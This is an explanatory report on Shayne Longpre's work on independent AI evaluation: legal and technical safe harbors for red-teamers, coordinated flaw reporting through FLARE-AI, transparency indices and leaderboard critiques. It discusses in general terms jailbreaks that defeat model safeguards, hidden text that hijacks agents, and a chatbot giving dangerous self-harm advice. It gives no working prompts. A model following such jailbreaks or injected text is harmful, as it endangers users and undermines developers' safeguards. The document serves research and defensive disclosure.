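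She needs both promises to publish safely and keep working. With neither, she may lose the account for good, along with any other research that depends on it, and the company could sue her for breaking its terms. With only the legal promise, she could publish without fear of a lawsuit from the company, but she could not go back to check whether it had fixed the flaw. With only the technical promise, she could appeal and get her account back, or avoid the suspension by registering first, but the company's lawyers could still threaten her over the paper. Neither promise would protect her if she had posted the working prompts online on the first day, because that would have broken the reporting rules.

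Both promises leave the researcher exposed to criminal law, because a company can give up its own civil claims but cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Some material is illegal to generate for any purpose, which is a particular problem for anyone testing whether image generators produce child sexual abuse material. Many breaches of the computer-access law can also be crimes. Department of Justice policy is that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). Longpre and colleagues asked governments to close this gap with clear guidelines or, where necessary, legislation.

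### Objections to the proposal

A promise not to sue testers or suspend their accounts could also protect people who want the harmful answers for themselves. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can judge afterwards against fixed rules. Someone who falsely claims to be a researcher and never reports a flaw would not be protected. Judging conduct afterwards works better for the legal promise, since lawsuits come after the event anyway, than for account access. A malicious user who keeps access during a review may already have the answers he wanted. Requiring registration reduces that risk but excludes some honest testers. Longpre and colleagues also say the trade-off needs more empirical study.

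The evidence that company rules deter research is thin. It comes from informal discussions among Longpre, his co-authors and their colleagues, who described researchers avoiding risky topics, sharing results only with close contacts and waiting to see what happened to others. Longpre and his co-authors call this an imperfect sample because it leaves out people who never started such research. That could understate the problem, but the people in the sample also had reasons to want a safe harbor. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and they list dozens of published studies that broke through models' safeguards, so plenty of research went ahead. The suspensions show that the risk was real, but nobody had measured how much research it prevented.

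It is also unclear how far a voluntary promise binds the company that makes it. The legal promise probably has some force, since a company that has publicly authorized a test would struggle to convince a judge that the test was unauthorized. A promise of "all reasonable efforts" gives a suspended researcher much less to rely on, and a company can rewrite its policy for future tests. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. In a 2025 Stanford policy brief, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues called the companies' record since then uneven and said that policymakers should make safe harbors mandatory if companies did not adopt them.

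### Models that need no account

Researchers can avoid suspension by testing an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Longpre and colleagues gave this as one reason Meta's Llama models were popular for red teaming. The tester runs the model on her own computer, so the developer sees no prompts and has no account to close. She can also examine the model's internal workings, and the model will not change halfway through an experiment. She could still lose permission to use Llama 2, because Meta kept the right to withdraw it. Testing a downloaded model also cannot replace testing a commercial chatbot, which has its own filters and millions of users.

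A developer who releases a model this way cannot monitor how people use it or take it back. Longpre co-authored a 2024 paper on the risks and benefits of such releases, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, led by Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani. It argues for measuring marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. For example, a model that can write phishing emails adds little risk if they are just as easy to write without it. The paper found that existing studies of misuse were not good enough to establish the size of the marginal risk. That finding was based on the evidence of early 2024 and doesn't carry over to much more capable models. The method also suits the safe harbor debate, where the question would be how much harm a protected tester could do that a malicious user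 with an ordinary account could not.

### How companies and governments responded

The clearest case of the proposal changing a company's rules came before the paper was published. In January 2024, after seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope of both unclear.

The open letter appeared with the paper in March 2024 and asked companies for both a legal and a technical safe harbor. DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reported over 100 signatories in the first days, including the journalist Julia Angwin, the AI auditing researcher Deb Raji and the former European Parliament member Marietje Schaake. The total later passed 350.

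Researchers were also seeking protection through the US Copyright Office, which considers exemptions to Section 1201 every three years. A petition for an exemption covering research on bias in generative AI was filed in June 2023, and the request grew to include other "trustworthiness" research. Longpre spoke on a panel at the April 2024 hearing (US Copyright Office, *Section 1201 Public Hearing Class 4*, 2024). NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency that the Office must consult, supported enabling the research.

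The Office refused the exemption that October. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from Section 1201. Another official told IPWatchdog that the decision was not a judgment on the research itself (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024). According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Hacking Policy Council welcomed the Office's reasoning, having argued that such tests don't violate Section 1201. If the Office is right, the copyright clause in the legal safe harbor guards against a fairly small danger, and the promise about accounts matters more.

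In a February 2025 brief, Klyman and colleagues reported that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection for outside testers. They reused the 2024 paper's comparison of the seven companies, but noted that after the paper came out, Anthropic began paying for new jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) that worked across many requests in high-risk fields such as biological weapons and hacking. The brief doesn't show that the paper prompted this.

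The EU adopted language close to the proposal in July 2025. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies that sign "will not take any legal or technical retaliation against the independent external evaluators" for their tests or for publishing the results. This protection applies only if evaluators do not intentionally disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, seriously endanger the public or use their findings to threaten anyone, and if they follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days, compared with the usual 90 days in the 2024 proposal.

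The code gives evaluators more than Longpre and colleagues asked for, including free access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. But it covers far fewer people, since companies select the evaluators under criteria they publish, and the promise does not clearly extend to a researcher who starts testing uninvited. The code is voluntary, and this chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The chapter's chairs wrote it assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

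The evidence that the 2024 proposal influenced the code is circumstantial. Schaake signed the open letter and later chaired one of the code's working groups, and the proposal and the code both combine legal and technical protection. But the Knight First Amendment Institute had proposed a safe harbor for social media research in 2022, and the conditions resemble ordinary cybersecurity rules, so the drafters could have reached the same wording without drawing on the 2024 proposal.

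In January 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on HackerOne's standard safe harbor for AI research. HackerOne lists a memo by Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre among the recommendations it follows, along with a 2025 proposal for reporting AI flaws that Longpre led. Companies that adopt the standard agree not to sue good-faith researchers and to support them if others do. They cannot decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively, which addresses the complaint about "sole discretion". HackerOne's description covers legal action but does not mention account suspensions.

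Both kinds of protection appear in *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). Longpre is not an author, but their account of the problem follows the abstract of the 2024 paper almost word for word. They recommend safe harbors for researchers and for professional auditors who examine a company's confidential systems. But if an auditor approves a dangerous system and the law shields everyone involved, people harmed by the system may have nobody to sue. Brundage and colleagues therefore reject blanket immunity and want the protection to depend on following best practice.

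The leading companies' own programs remained narrower in 2026. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic, where Longpre now works, defined good-faith research as testing done solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and allowed only the steps needed to prove that it existed. Anthropic said it supported researchers' right to publish but wanted to coordinate the timing. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in March. It pays, for example, for showing that hidden text can hijack an AI agent at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. In the announcement, OpenAI does not promise to protect researchers from lawsuits or account suspensions. OpenAI tests some jailbreaks in private programs instead. Researchers must apply to join its biology program and, if accepted, sign a nondisclosure agreement.

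## Reporting AI flaws and checking company claims from outside

A researcher who has permission to test a system still has to decide what to do with a flaw she finds. A prompt that defeats one chatbot's safeguards often works on competing chatbots too, because companies build similar models from similar data. If she tells one company, it can fix its own product, but it has little reason to warn its rivals. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre says some people posted jailbreaks on X, where anyone could copy them. Others told a single company or kept quiet because they feared a ban or prosecution.

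Software security researchers report flaws through a routine called coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells everyone who has to fix the flaw and publishes it after an agreed time. When many companies are involved, an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them all. The routine is harder to apply to AI because a chatbot may give a dangerous answer to one request in fifty, and its developer can change the model without notice, after which nobody can reproduce the problem.

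Longpre and his co-authors also want flaw reporting to cover more than security. They define a flaw as any condition or behavior that allows a breach of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not it has hurt anyone. An incident is an event in which harm has occurred. A chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine has a flaw, and a patient falling ill from that dose would be an incident.

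### The 2025 proposal

In March 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a system for reporting AI flaws. They came from 24 organizations, including universities, bug-reporting platforms, Google and Microsoft. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarized the system's three parts in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

The first is a standard report that names the system and the time of the test, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. For a flaw in what a model writes, the report should also give the share of relevant prompts that produce the bad output, so that a company can tell a frequent failure from a single odd answer.

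The second part is a disclosure program at each company, with a safe harbor for people who follow its rules. Many companies offered only an email address for reports. Longpre and Appel wanted an interface where people could report flaws anonymously and then help the company reproduce and fix them. They also wanted companies to accept reports about safety and trustworthiness as well as security.

The third part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to everyone affected. They could include the model's developer, the sites that host it, companies that build apps on it and government agencies. The center would also decide how long to keep a sensitive flaw confidential and handle requests for more time. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) called the center perhaps the most ambitious of the three ideas. A company can open a reporting program on its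 own, but a center needs staff, money and the trust of competing companies.

The group could draw on a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024, where 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Longpre helped write up the trial. Participants received a description of the model's intended uses and had to support their reports with statistics, and a panel ruled on the reports. The trial showed that outsiders can find and report flaws when the developer has invited them and anyone can download the model, but doing the same for closed commercial models is harder.

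### FLARE-AI and the survey of existing forms

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the standard report into a working website. Longpre led the project with Elaine Zhu of Northeastern University, Carson Ezell of Harvard and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face. The team compared 12 existing reporting systems before building the site.

| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Allows anonymity | Shares or coordinates reports |
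|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bug program | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, content reports | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| OpenAI, security reports through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
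| AI Vulnerability Database | 6 | 13–19 | No | No |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | 9 | 10 | No | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC, a public incident repository | 9 | 10 | No | No |
| OECD framework, not yet a public form | 7 | 29 | No | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

The survey and interviews revealed five problems. Many AI researchers did not know that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had forms for reporting flaws. The forms often did not make clear which flaws they covered, and each organization used its own categories. Google, for example, defined four kinds of prompt attack but accepted only three in its bug program.

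The forms also left out details that recipients needed. A company has to know which version of a model misbehaved and whether the user reached it through a website, an app or another company's product, yet most forms asked only for the model's name. Only CERT's and Google's asked whether the flaw was already public, which affects how urgent it is.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers shared the flaw reports they received with competitors, so a researcher who wanted to alert every affected developer had to fill in a separate form for each. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimated in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that notifying a dozen organizations could take a day or more.

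The last problem is that attaching a child sexual abuse image as evidence may itself be a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its form.

Between June and August 2025, the team showed early versions of FLARE-AI to 49 experts from 32 organizations. Researchers who report flaws wanted a short form, while the companies and agencies that receive reports wanted a detailed one. The experts also caught wording problems. The "policy violations" field became "potential policy violations" because filling in the original seemed like admitting wrongdoing. The form now has separate questions about how serious a flaw is for one person and for society, since a chatbot's flattery may do little harm in one conversation but a lot across millions.

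Nearly half of the 49 experts came from organizations that also employ the paper's authors, and almost all the organizations were North American or European. The experts' advice probably improved the form, but it is not an independent assessment.

### One report about several models

The doctoral student in the earlier example found that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people who want to harm themselves. If she tries her prompts on two other companies' chatbots and gets similar answers, she has three companies to tell.

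FLARE-AI begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question stops the report and directs her to the proper authorities. She knows of no one who has been harmed, and the flaw endangers ordinary users without an attacker, so she answers no to all three. The form classifies her report as a hazard and shows no questions about an attacker's methods.

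She then fills in the six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the systems involved, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of harm and the time. The identifier does not have to be a name, because contact details are optional. Once she selects the three chatbots, the form shows her the companies' relevant policies. She can add the steps to reproduce the flaw, how often each chatbot gave dangerous advice and whether she plans to publish.

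FLARE-AI turns her answers into a JSON-LD file, which software can read. Every entry has a standard label, so the recipient's software can find the date or the names of the affected systems without a person retyping them. The format also links each system to its developer, and FLARE-AI can convert the report for organizations, such as CERT, that have their own formats.

In the last step, FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on what she entered, here the three developers and perhaps an incident database. She can change the list, or download the file and send it herself. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default. Because she chooses the recipients, who finds out no longer depends on one company's willingness to help its rivals.

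### Use since the launch

When the site opened on July 1, 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that could deliver reports only to a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. For reports to anyone else, it produced a file and a list of addresses. The research paper mentions dozens of possible recipients and help from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but helping to design the form does not commit those companies to acting on the reports they receive.

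One recipient, CERT, has confirmed a connection through VINCE, its system for handling software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists review reports from FLARE-AI and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give a flaw a CVE number, the standard identifier for publicly known security flaws. This arrangement is close to the center proposed in 2025. FLARE-AI has no staff to judge reports or decide how long they should stay confidential, so it depends on organizations like CERT for that.

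It is unclear how many reports FLARE-AI has delivered since its launch, or whether the major developers now receive them directly. A month after the launch, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks. That same week, Antipov (2026) reported in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE* on another platform for sharing AI incidents. If such platforms cannot exchange reports, they will add to the fragmentation that the FLARE-AI team wanted to reduce.

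Nobody has shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. In early trials, security researchers used it to report real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed the parts that confused them. Experts who already want to report a flaw can therefore probably complete the form. To test for the other effects, the team would have to compare flaws reported with and without FLARE-AI, counting how many affected companies learned of each flaw and how soon they fixed it. Longpre and colleagues leave such tests to future work.

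A US bill introduced in June 2026 could give such a system government backing. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set up a reporting program. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill, according to Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026). But *Ross, Hurd, Beyer Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen AI Security*, from the Office of Congresswoman Deborah Ross, describes a voluntary program in which developers disclose flaws in their own models, so an outside researcher might still have to persuade the developer to disclose a flaw.

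### Risks of easier reporting

A collection of unfixed flaws is valuable to attackers. Longpre and colleagues answer that FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, which removes the most obvious target. But a report sent to twelve organizations can leak from any of them, and the paper's appendix describes ways for recipients to retrieve reports and export them in bulk, which implies that someone will store them. The risk still seems worth taking for a jailbreak that works on many models, because the alternatives are often a public post or a warning to only one of the companies at risk. But the most dangerous flaws should go to fewer recipients than the form might suggest.

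Small developers face a different problem, because a team of five has to read the incoming reports that a large company could write software to sort. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight that reporting schemes can attract a flood of issues, many of them not serious. AI makes this worse because it can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) describes 55 software vulnerabilities published from a single source, 54 of which AI had invented. The invented ones still reached the US government's official database, and one received the maximum severity score. FLARE-AI's short form and anonymous reports help spammers as well as honest people. Security researchers asked the FLARE-AI team to detect near-duplicates, which would catch repeated reports but not original fakes.

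People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. A jailbreak that yields bomb-making instructions clearly counts, but a chatbot's political slant or excessive flattery is harder to classify. FLARE-AI accepts reports of any kind and lets recipients decide. That is sensible for a form, because researchers should not have to settle the argument before reporting something. It also means that a company can receive a clear report, decide that the behavior is acceptable and do nothing.

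### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A flaw report covers one failure. Longpre also worked on three broader projects, which examine what companies disclose about their models, how the models rank and what people use them for.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index began in October 2023 as a scorecard for ten companies. Longpre was the third of its eight authors, after Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman. The team wrote 100 yes-or-no questions about how a company builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. One question is whether the company discloses the sources of its training data. Two researchers scored each answer from public information, and the companies could contest the results before publication. The average score was 37 out of 100, and Meta scored highest with 54.

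For the second edition, in May 2024, the team asked companies to submit the information themselves, and the average rose to 58. Longpre was again a co-author of the third edition, from December 2025, which scored 13 companies. The average fell to 40, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how their models were used and what effects they had after release.

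The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much individual companies changed, because the third edition had new and often harder questions and included companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. The gap between IBM and xAI is stronger evidence, because both faced the same questions in the same year. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of them and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses and may have less to lose from disclosure than a company with a popular chatbot. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe or its data lawfully obtained, since companies earn points for disclosing a practice, whether it is good or bad.

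### The Leaderboard Illusion

Chatbot Arena ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the one they prefer. The site turns millions of these votes into chess-style ratings. By 2025 companies were citing their Arena rank when they launched new models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, argued that competition on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard was uneven. Longpre was the ninth of 13 authors. The team examined about two million votes on 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that a few large companies could test many unreleased versions in private and then choose which to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest score among them would still be about two standard deviations too high on average, by luck alone.

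The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A company can learn from this data what Arena voters ask and which answers they prefer. In one experiment, training a model on it raised the model's score on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The Arena's operators replied that any company could test as many versions as it liked, that they had announced private testing in 2024 and that they published scores only for publicly available models. They said the paper had undercounted open models. They also pointed out that the related test was a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI model, so it did not measure a gain in Arena votes.

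The last objection is fair, and the experiment is weak evidence of how many places a company could climb. A company that tries several versions and releases the best may also be releasing a better model. But the reply does not solve the main problem, which is that readers of the leaderboard could not see how many attempts lay behind a score. The choice of version also matters. Meta's high rank for Llama 4 came from a version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download placed far lower when the Arena tested it. The Arena said Meta had misread its policy, and it tightened the rules.

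Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models compete on the Arena. That is a reason to check the paper's estimates of who received how much data, but the private versions existed regardless.

### The AI Observatory

Companies also publish reports on what people do with their chatbots, and outsiders usually have no way to check them. The AI Observatory, which Longpre led with the Stanford PhD candidate Anka Reuel, is a public platform meant to provide an independent source. Guo reported in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that the team combined seven existing datasets of conversations collected with users' consent between 2023 and 2025. The combined data holds 24,521 conversations and 85,633 exchanges, from 5,000 users and 52 models. Anthropic, where Longpre now works, is one of the companies whose reports such a project can check.

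These 5,000 people chose to share their conversations, so they are not a random sample of all users. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a failing marriage is probably less willing to share. A random sample of this size would let the Observatory estimate the proportion of users who ask for, say, medical advice to within about 1.4 percentage points. Self-selection could make the estimate less accurate than that, and more volunteers of the same kind would not correct the error. Each person also contributed about five conversations on average, so the 24,521 conversations provide less information than the same number from separate people would.

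How each dataset was collected also matters. WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, comes from users who opt in, while people who post conversations online tend to choose funny or impressive ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which compares WildChat with a collection of publicly shared chats, warns that differences between the two combine the effects of collection method, users' countries and model versions. The shared chats also include 94,086 from ChatGPT but only 911 from Claude.

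The same difficulty affects comparisons within the Observatory. Longpre told Guo that no single company's report gives the whole picture, and Guo writes that the reports tended to miss differences between models. But 5,000 users across 52 models is only about 100 per model, even before allowing for how each dataset found them. A small difference between two popular chatbots could easily come from the sampling, though a large one is worth investigating.

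So the Observatory can show that people use chatbots in ways that company reports leave out, and suggest which uses deserve a closer look. It cannot show how common those uses are among the hundreds of millions of chatbot users. Its conversations also end in 2025, and both the models and their users have changed a good deal since.

Companies can draw much better samples. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses 249,834 randomly chosen conversations from Claude's free and paid consumer plans, about ten times as many as the Observatory has. But Anthropic ran the analysis with its own software, and the study covers only Claude. According to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, Anthropic let outside researchers ask their own questions in a project on 750,000 Claude conversations, but it kept the raw data and reviewed every result before releasing it. The most reliable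 figures would come from a random sample that outsiders could draw and analyze themselves, but that would mean letting them read the private conversations of people who never agreed to take part in research.
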